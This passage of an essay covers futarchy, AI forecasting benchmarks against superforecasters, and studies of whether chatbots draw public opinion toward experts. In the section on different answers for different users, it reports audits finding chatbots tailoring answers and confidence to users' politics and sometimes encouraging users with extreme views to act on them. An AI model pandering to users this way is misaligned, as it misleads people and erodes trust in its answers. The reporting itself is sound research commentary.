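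A trader who thinks the law would raise the index to 106 will buy the first contract for less than $106, and her buying pushes its price up. People who expect a lower figure sell to her. When the prices settle, the first contract costs $104 and the second $103. Traders as a group therefore expect the index to reach 104 with the law and 103 without it, so the law passes. The exchange refunds everyone in the second market, and the holders of the first contract wait five years. Anyone who bought at $104 makes $3 per contract if the index then stands at 107, and loses $3 if it stands at 101.

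Here voters have chosen the goal, and traders risking money have made the factual judgement. A trader who misjudges a housing policy loses money, while a minister who misjudges it can blame events or leave office before the flood.

Once the law passes, though, the refund means nobody will ever learn whether 103 was a good forecast. In five years everyone will know how the country did with the law, but the comparison that decided the matter will still depend on a guess about how it would have done without it.

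### How the prices could mislead

Futarchy's main fault is that a price can reflect correlation when the government needs to know about cause. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In 2025, people might have rightly expected a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. This could be because an economy already in trouble would help the Democrats win and then stay in trouble. The forecast would not help a voter choose between the parties.

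The flood-plain prices could have the same cause. Suppose the law would actually *lower* the index by one point, whether the economy is strong or weak. Without the law, the index would reach 109 in a strong economy and 99 in a weak one, and traders think the two equally likely. Suppose also that ministers have the final say and have seen private tax figures, so they have a 60% chance of passing the law if the economy is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. Passing the law is then a sign of a strong economy. If the law passes, traders should expect an index of 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 98 = 104. If it doesn't, they should expect 0.4 × 109 + 0.6 × 99 = 103.

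| | Index if the law passes | Index if the law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong economy | 108 | 109 |
| Weak economy | 98 | 99 |
| Market price | 104 | 103 |

The law does harm in both rows, nobody has traded foolishly, and the prices still favour it.

Hanson replies that this bias appears when whoever decides knows something that traders do not. He proposes basing the decision on prices alone, at a time announced in advance, and letting insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know before the decision. Deciding a small share of cases at random would also help, because a random decision cannot depend on the state of the economy. Wagner's Congress follows the first remedy, because its laws pass automatically.

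I expect this to work better in theory than in a real government. Courts would still strike down some laws and ministers would still delay others, and each exception would bring back some of the bias. Few voters would want officials to decide on flood defences by coin toss.

Markets may also be thin, with too few traders for the price to carry much information. Few investors want to tie up money for five years in a bet on a minor housing bill. Alexander notes that exchanges have been slow to offer any conditional markets, partly because refunds are a nuisance and customers prefer to bet on sport. In a thin market, a developer who stands to gain fifty million dollars from the law might buy enough contracts to move a one-point gap.

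Hanson proposes to fix thin markets by having a sponsor subsidize an automated trader that always offers a price, so that anyone with good information can profit from it even when nobody else is trading. He also argues that manipulators who push a price away from the truth give other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. In a laboratory experiment he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders with a reason to inflate the price failed to make it less accurate, because the others expected this and adjusted their own offers. The developer is a harder case, because the developer has fifty million dollars at stake, far more than anyone in the experiment did.

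Recent experience with betting exchanges has not been encouraging. *Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Koppl, 2026) argues that insiders have the advantage, contrary to what promoters claim. Insiders can make prices more accurate, which is why Hanson wants them to trade, but they may also drive away the ordinary traders whose losses pay for everyone else's research. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, by the scientist and entrepreneur Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026), lists suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings and threats against journalists.

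The thermometers and the journalists worry me more than the insiders. A bettor who tampers with a thermometer changes the official result, so people who bet on the true temperature lose money to him. Hanson's argument that manipulators lose money on their mistakes does not cover this. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) connects such scandals to Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Under futarchy, people would gain much more from manipulating the measures, because a welfare index would decide laws as well as bets. A lobby could gain more from skewing a survey of social trust than any gambler could.

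Servan-Schreiber says an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago proved that prediction markets work without real money. Play money would remove gamblers' motive for cheating, but a lobbyist who wants a law passed would still have a reason to cheat.

Finally, the index may leave out something important or cover the wrong period. The flood plain in this example floods badly about once in thirty years, so the chance of a bad flood within the five years that count is only about 16% (1 − (29/30)^5), while the cheap houses raise the index every year. Even perfectly informed traders would give the flood too little weight, because their bets don't depend on anything that happens after year five. Hanson replies that representatives can revise the index whenever they notice a fault, and that every government already pursues some mixture of goals, which it might as well write down. That seems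 fair, though a minister with vague goals can still notice a danger that nobody included in the index.

In *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), Lizka Vaintrob reviewed the system's problems and concluded that the effective altruism community, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, should not spend resources promoting it. Wagner, by contrast, thinks futarchy needs supporters who will persuade organisations to try it and find out where it works.

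In the Future of Life Institute episode on "Peace Through Prophecy", one speaker said that nobody had yet tried ideas like these and that many problems remained. But by October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, markets of this kind governed $50.5 million across 22 cryptocurrency organisations. These markets do test the mechanics, but under easier conditions than a country would face. An organisation that issues its own tradable token can use the token's price as its index, whereas a country has no such number and would have to settle what welfare means.

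### How to score a forecast

Governments might use forecasts without letting a market make their decisions, and AI can produce forecasts much more cheaply. The question is how good AI forecasts are.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tim Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting checkable predictions from experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill, whom he called *superforecasters*, and they are now the benchmark for AI systems to beat.

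The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a river will flood this year, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it floods and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

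Squaring the error penalizes false confidence. If the true chance of a flood is 70%, a forecaster who honestly says 70% has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% to sound impressive averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%.

ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters, converts the average Brier score into an index on which higher is better. It subtracts the square root of the average from one and multiplies by 100. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and the 70% forecast of a flood that did come scores 70.

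### AI against the best human forecasters

Harford reports that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on this index and the best specialised AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61. All of these scores are closer to what coin-tossing would earn than to a perfect score, although chance alone probably makes much of the remaining gap impossible to close.

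The specialised systems usually consist of ordinary models inside a program that organises their research. The leading one in July came from the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards anything outdated or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

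ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from templates that software fills with published statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. Looking up a lot of history helps with these, and machines are good at that. *Market questions* come from public forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events, with little history to draw on. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converts these scores to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the best AI's error was roughly 50% higher.

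That lead disappeared within months. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above their median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had earlier projected overall parity for November 2026, a few months later than it happened.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity with superforecasters relies on those 2024 answers. The superforecasters also worked alone, under time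 pressure and on many questions, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns sixteen or more to each question and lets them revise their answers as news comes in.

The results are consistent with parity but don't prove it. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison much fairer.

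Another objection is that the market questions may not measure a model's own forecasting ability, since ForecastBench can supply the current market price and some models have simply repeated it. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between the answers of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and the prices in its prompt. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on the supplied prices. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, 442 did worse than the price they received, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

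This counts against human forecasters as much as the machines, and it matters for any society that wants to govern by such forecasts. A program that copies an accurate market price gets a good score, but somebody still has to do the research that made the price accurate, and people may stop doing it if machines collect the rewards.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Both sides answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots cannot see the human answers. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals' probability. If the professionals say 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20.

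The bots' average score was −20 in the second quarter of 2025. It improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The summer gap is like saying 59.8% when the professionals say 60%, and it is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Pooling all 274 bots gave a worse score of −12.08, so the weak forecasters dragged the strong ones down.

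Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring round, in which the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 99 questions, so the pattern may not last.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone, are similar but noisier. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander's earlier essay, reports that in spring 2026 people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes led and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people.

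De Neufville used to think that people were ahead because forecasting relied on a feel for how things tend to go, which people acquire by living. He now suspects that human forecasters often fall back on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. A machine can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

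People disagree about how much better AI forecasters will get. Alexander expects them to be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027 if the trend continues. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and good human forecasters are already close to that limit. The results so far fit both views, because AI would approach the human level whether it later passed it or stalled there.

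### The questions governments most need answered

Futarchy depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a law passes, and AI has been weaker at these. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test, models from about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as though they had not fully accounted for the "if". Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was improving but still behind the top superforecasters. A better test was due within months.

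Causal questions are harder still, but here AI might eventually do something that markets can't. Alexander wondered whether one could just ask a model the causal question. The experts he spoke to were unenthusiastic, but they pointed out that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed. In the flood-plain example, this means asking about a strong economy and a weak economy separately, and in both cases the forecast is worse with the law than without it. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but a machine could forecast them all at modest cost. However, the forecaster has to think of the right circumstances. If nobody includes the state of the economy, the forecasts can favour the harmful law, just as the market prices did.

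Checking such answers is difficult because history happens only once. The institute gets around this by having AI forecast games of *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the decision caused. Skill at forecasting these games may not carry over to parliaments, but the games could at least show whether a model can tell the three kinds of question apart.

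Forecasters of every kind have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts deny that this needs a special explanation. This weakness matters for "Peace Through Prophecy" because its plot depends on accurate forecasts of AI progress from markets and AI analysts.

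Somebody must also choose the questions. Good Judgment found in trials that AI wrote ambiguous questions, assumed data that did not exist, and missed the politics that made a question worth asking. De Neufville adds that the systems sometimes misapply probability or give too much weight to their own reasoning, though he notes that people do too.

### Whether anyone has decided better

There seems to be no published case of a government, company or charity making better decisions because it consulted AI forecasters. The nearest example is from trading, where one founder told Alexander that his program had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. If this is true, the program made many good decisions, but only about which bets to place, and the founder said it had already taken most of the easy money.

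Cost is no longer much of a reason for institutions to go without forecasts. Few have ever used a panel of human superforecasters, because one takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, and for eight dollars, it produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The outcome won't be known until 2040, but the agreement suggests that a charity could get something close to an expert's answer for about eight dollars.

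Once the charity has the answer, it still has to decide what to do. As de Neufville says, a single probability is of limited use to decision-makers, who need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI can help because, unlike a panel, it can keep answering follow-up questions. Forethought points to an obstacle inside organisations, where a particular person has to stake their reputation on a new forecasting tool before anyone will use it.

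Politicians can also obstruct forecasting or ignore its results. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency tried to set up a prediction market on geopolitical events, but the plan failed quickly when members of Congress objected to betting on national security. Servan-Schreiber recalls that some thought it might even help terrorists. AI forecasts involve no betting, so they avoid the objection to it. But Alexander doubts that politicians who ignore a consensus of experts will listen to one more expert just because it is a machine. He hopes that years of conspicuously accurate forecasts might rebuild some of the trust that experts have lost.

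Harford worries about what people would lose if they did listen to AI forecasts. Tetlock and his colleagues Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that people tend to become less polarised when they take part in forecasting tournaments, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind. A ministry that buys its probabilities for eight dollars misses this benefit because its staff don't do the forecasting themselves. Harford also cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's warning that the surest way to predict what people will do is to control them, which is uncomfortable when some of the world's most powerful companies own the forecasting systems.

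Alexander has already faced a small version of the problem. He asked the AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, roughly like an early version of the Delhi Accords. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His political allies had been putting money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably too different from those the systems had been shown to forecast well, and he kept hoping for the treaty. He may well be right, given the systems' record on AI questions, but he admits that it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

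## Whether chatbots draw the public towards expert opinion

Alexander consulted specialised forecasters that most people will never use. Ordinary chatbots reach far more people, and in early 2026 several writers argued that these chatbots were already making public opinion better informed, although nobody had built them to do that.

### Why chatbots might bring people closer to the experts

In January 2026 an American immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Eric Levitz recounts in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that someone asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, whether the video supported this claim, and Grok contradicted Musk. The journalist Dylan Matthews notes in *Pro-social media* that rival chatbots gave much the same answer, and he builds a theory on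 the episode.

Matthews divides communication technologies into *diverging* ones, which push people's pictures of reality apart, and *converging* ones, which bring them together. The printing press was diverging. It spread Protestant ideas and let scholars notice contradictions between texts that no twelfth-century monk could have read side by side. Social media is diverging because its algorithms choose different material for each user. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts.

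Matthews groups chatbots with television. Developers train chatbots on very similar text, and the chatbots answer everyone in basically the same way until a user adds instructions or background. He cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking about something, rather than producing writing or completing a task.

People could also converge on nonsense, so the optimists need a reason to think that chatbots favour accurate views. The philosopher Dan Williams offered one in a March 2026 essay, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits with the word "technocratising". Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to the public's own beliefs and prejudices, and that language models are shifting it back. According to Hvylya's news report on the essay, *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, he compares language models to the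 official bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann wanted a century ago. These bureaus would gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens who could not investigate the modern world for themselves.

Training data explains only part of any tendency chatbots have to draw the public towards expert opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes a language model as a link between its users and the people who wrote the texts it learned from. Those writers include many scientists and reporters, but also cranks. The columnist Chris Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, objects that models absorb the prejudices of social media along with everything else.

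Commercial pressure may therefore matter more. A video platform earns at least as much from a flat-Earth film as from an astrophysics lecture if the film holds people's attention. But a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. A company could in principle build a model that was accurate for lawyers and flattering for everyone else, though Levitz doubts in Vox that this is easy, because a bias added for political reasons tends to damage the model's reasoning elsewhere. The commercial argument is better than MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that users will prefer honest models, because it doesn't require voters to want accuracy if law firms and banks are paying for it. It is weaker if a company that can't win business customers relies on advertising instead.

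Williams also thinks chatbots are better than human experts at explaining. Someone who distrusts vaccines can ask about the study that worried her, then ask ten more questions, and the chatbot will not get tired or sneer. Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* reports Williams's view that experts often come across as condescending, which makes people defensive. Levitz adds that chatbot conversations are usually private, so a person can admit a mistake without losing face.

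There is some evidence that chatbots' answers are good. Levitz describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot, to check a claim. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but only when the researchers used its developer interface, whereas the public mostly uses Grok through replies on X. In July 2025 a faulty update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" on X, showing that a company can very quickly change what its chatbot tells people, even by accident.

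### What the Financial Times measured

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to quantify the idea in an article of 28 March 2026. He took Americans' views on policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, and compared them with what chatbots said on the same subjects. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* puts the number of survey responses in the tens of thousands.

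He concluded that every major chatbot pulls people away from the extremes. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, which moved most people rightward but moderated committed conservatives. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly to the left and those on the far left to the right. He also found that chatbots almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, while people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to hold such beliefs.

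The pulls were calculated from simulated conversations, not observed in real people. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that the "users" were language models. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions drawn from the survey and the other half none, and had them all discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's original position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

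This formula produces convergence almost automatically. Suppose two users stand at 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). A chatbot that gives both of them an answer at 5 moves the first to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 and the second to 7.4, which narrows the gap between them from 6 to 4.8.

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Where the formula puts them | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4.8 |
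| 10 and 10 | 3.6 and 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 6.0 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.8 and 8.2 | 6.4 |

A chatbot that argued for the far-right position with every user would close the gap as much as a moderate one would. The gap stays the same only if the chatbot repeats each user's opinion back, and widens only if the chatbot takes a more extreme position than the user. So Burn-Murdoch measured the chatbots' positions and how much their answers depended on the user. The amount of movement came from the 20%.

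Rosen-Birch says there is no good source for the assumption that everyone moves 20% of the way towards a chatbot's view. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study were trying to persuade people, which chatbots don't normally do when someone asks about immigration. The study also did not find that everyone moves that far.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a left-wing post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, also questions the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that Burn-Murdoch's survey data was designed to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans, so the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, part of the apparent moderation is a pull away from fairly ordinary Democratic views. The blogger also wonders why the charts still show large groups on either side after the chatbots have supposedly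 drawn everyone in. The formula explains this, because a pull of one fifth leaves four fifths of every gap in place.

These criticisms weaken the finding about conspiracy theories less, because it does not depend on the scale or the formula. But that finding is also only about what chatbots tell people.

### What people believe after using a chatbot

A good answer improves public opinion only if people ask the question, believe the answer and remember it. Many don't ask. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* calls chatbots an emerging source of election information, but 71% of respondents in the survey it reports, from the week before the 2026 Scottish election, said they never used them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard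 to produce on a large scale.

The most direct evidence on real users comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. The 13% figure is probably an upper limit, because only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had got political information in the previous four weeks. Most people who had used chatbots this way thought them accurate and neutral. About half felt that the chatbot had influenced their perspective, more often in a liberal direction than a conservative one.

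The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and then rated the statements again.

Both groups became slightly better informed. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among people who searched the web, the rise was 0.08 and the fall 0.10. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for web searchers.

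Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does. Their statistical model estimated the difference at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Before the trial, they had decided to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that range. They therefore found no sign of a difference but did not rule out a modest one. For comparison, doing any research at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same measure.

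The trial does more to ease fears of harm than to support hopes of a gain. Williams and Matthews compare chatbots with social media, while the trial compared them with a search engine. Its results suggest that a voter who switches from a search engine to a chatbot ends up about as well informed as before. A voter who switches from scrolling through X may gain much more, but the trial didn't test that.

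Participants also agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones after researching a topic, and the shift was about the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. People who move left after asking a chatbot might therefore have done so after reading about the topic elsewhere.

In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither version changed beliefs about the facts more than the ordinary one did, which is surprising given how well AI does in persuasion experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that the sessions were short, all the participants came from one country, and newer models may behave differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were already old by 2026.

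### Different answers for different users

Matthews's argument depends on chatbots giving everyone roughly the same answer until they have some context about the user, and he thinks few people supply much. But chatbots can increasingly get that context without users having to supply it. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes how AI companies promote products that remember past conversations, search histories and social media feeds.

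*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a user's politics. Language models played users of various political leanings, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots at some length without stating their ideology outright. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on those views.

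These users were simulated, like Burn-Murdoch's, so the audit cannot show what real people would have come to believe. A chatbot that shifts its answers towards each user can also still bring users somewhat closer together. If the chatbot in the example above told one user 4 and the other 6, instead of telling both 5, it would still be more moderate than either of them, and under the formula the gap between them would still narrow, from 6 to 5.2. The varying confidence is more worrying, because two people who ask whether a vaccine is safe and get different degrees of reassurance have lost some of the shared reality that Matthews hopes for.

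Other audits find the same tendency, though not uniformly. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models, all of which shifted towards a user's politics once told what they were. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed in small talk before asking about subjects such as abortion. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. It also adapted its answers on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. The earlier Grok 3 had accommodated liberals as well as conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberals.

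Commercial pressure for accuracy probably protects answers about vaccines much better than answers about values. A law firm will notice if a model invents a precedent, but it has no reason to care how the model discusses abortion with a conservative.

Users may also choose chatbots that match their politics, even if each chatbot gives everyone the same answers. Television viewers in the 1960s had no such choice. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates. Most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one, but more than a third chose the left-leaning one.

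Voting advice is a harder case for optimists because experts have not established which party a person should support. Researchers at Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society tested models including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen in February and March 2026, around the time of a Danish general election. They had the models answer questionnaires written for parliamentary candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, every model's answers placed it at or to the left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

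The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre, and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, one of the country's main parties, first for any voter. Neither a leftward lean nor a pull to the centre would explain why the chatbots favoured both the Red–Green Alliance and Liberal Alliance. The researchers point out that most of the models were trained mainly on English-language and often American text, which may have included too little about Danish politics. Lead author Stephanie Brandl considers the chatbots unsuitable for election advice, partly because voters cannot check why a chatbot chose a party.

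### When the experts are wrong

If chatbots do bring most people round to expert opinion, how much this helps depends on how often the experts are right. For example, if experts are right about 90 of 100 factual questions, and 70% of the public sides with them on each one, the average person is right 66% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%). If everyone follows the experts, this rises to 90%. But on the ten questions the experts get wrong, nobody now holds the correct view. Previously 30% of people did, and they were the most likely to point out the mistake.

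Network television gave Americans a shared picture of the world, but it drew that picture largely from official sources and kept out people who turned out to be right. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for editorialising in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble, because the mood of the country and its news organisations had changed.

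Moderate opinion and expert opinion can also conflict, although Burn-Murdoch treats them as much the same. From Arse to Elbow gives the example of climate change, where news organisations tried to be balanced by giving airtime to lobbyists who disputed what most scientists had found. A moderate chatbot, taking a position halfway between the scientists and the lobbyists, would have been wrong.

Experts may also lack knowledge that ordinary people have. If the official flood map for a valley is wrong, the first people to know may be farmers whose parents saw the water reach the church. A chatbot can tell each farmer what the map shows, and each may conclude that the family story is exaggerated. The media scholar John Wihbey argues that AI learns from records of the past, while democracy often depends on bringing out knowledge that nobody has written down. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues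 for using AI to support public argument between people, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, because relying on any central authority to settle what is true makes people too confident in that authority.

Roper objects mainly to who owns chatbots. The companies that control them have replaced the old media owners, and he thinks these companies have no interest in challenging the powerful. Expert consensus is also easier to tamper with when it reaches the public through a handful of companies rather than hundreds of newspapers and universities.

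Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, that chatbots might reduce the variety of views in society, and that Lippmann was naive to trust experts to serve the public. In Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage*, he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and admits that it rests mainly on his own extensive use of chatbots. A philosopher who asks careful questions may well get better answers than most people do.

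Williams also expects the effect to be modest, because most people pay little attention to politics. In an earlier essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, he argued that critics of social media exaggerate how easily it manipulates people and overlook how many people want low-quality material. Resistance to persuasion and demand for low-quality material should also limit how much chatbots can improve the accuracy of people's beliefs. Williams thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do far more to weaken right-wing populism than any change in how they get their information.

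## Experiments on AI conversation, persuasion and agreement

Matthews and Williams write about chatbots answering questions in ordinary use. A chatbot given a specific task, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory or drafting a statement that two opposing groups can both sign, might change people's views much more. Two experiments from 2024 tried this, with promising results. The models they used are long out of date, but researchers are still testing how far the results hold.

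### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, though much of it is wrong, and they rely on different evidence from one another. A language model can respond to whatever each person brings up, which a leaflet can't do. Psychologists had mostly explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a wish for control or certainty, which implied that facts should do almost nothing to change them.

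The experiments involved 2,190 American believers, who described a theory in their own words, listed their evidence and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then talked for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue them out of the theory. The rest, the control group, talked with the model about a neutral topic. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both studies, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first, 27% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

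When the researchers followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. Belief fell less, by about six points, among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

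Researchers from the same circle have since extended the result. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that it holds for some of the oldest and most harmful conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was the same whether or not people thought they were talking to a machine.

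A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found a weaker effect in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They had people discuss theories about Covid-19 because they thought these mattered more to most people's lives than the Kennedy assassination, the most common topic in the original study. Belief fell 7.9 points more than in the control group. When the same chatbot posed as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, the difference from the control group was 13.8 points. The researchers had expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when presented as AI, because people would lose less face in front of a machine. They think distrust of AI may have grown since the earlier experiments, or may be greater on health topics.

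The gap between the two labels should be interpreted with some caution, because the team dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and such people may also be harder to persuade, although they started with similar levels of belief. Even the weaker effect is respectable by the standards of health corrections. But the chatbot in all these experiments was instructed to argue against the theory, so the results don't show what happens when it is instructed to argue for it.

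### Statements that a divided group can accept

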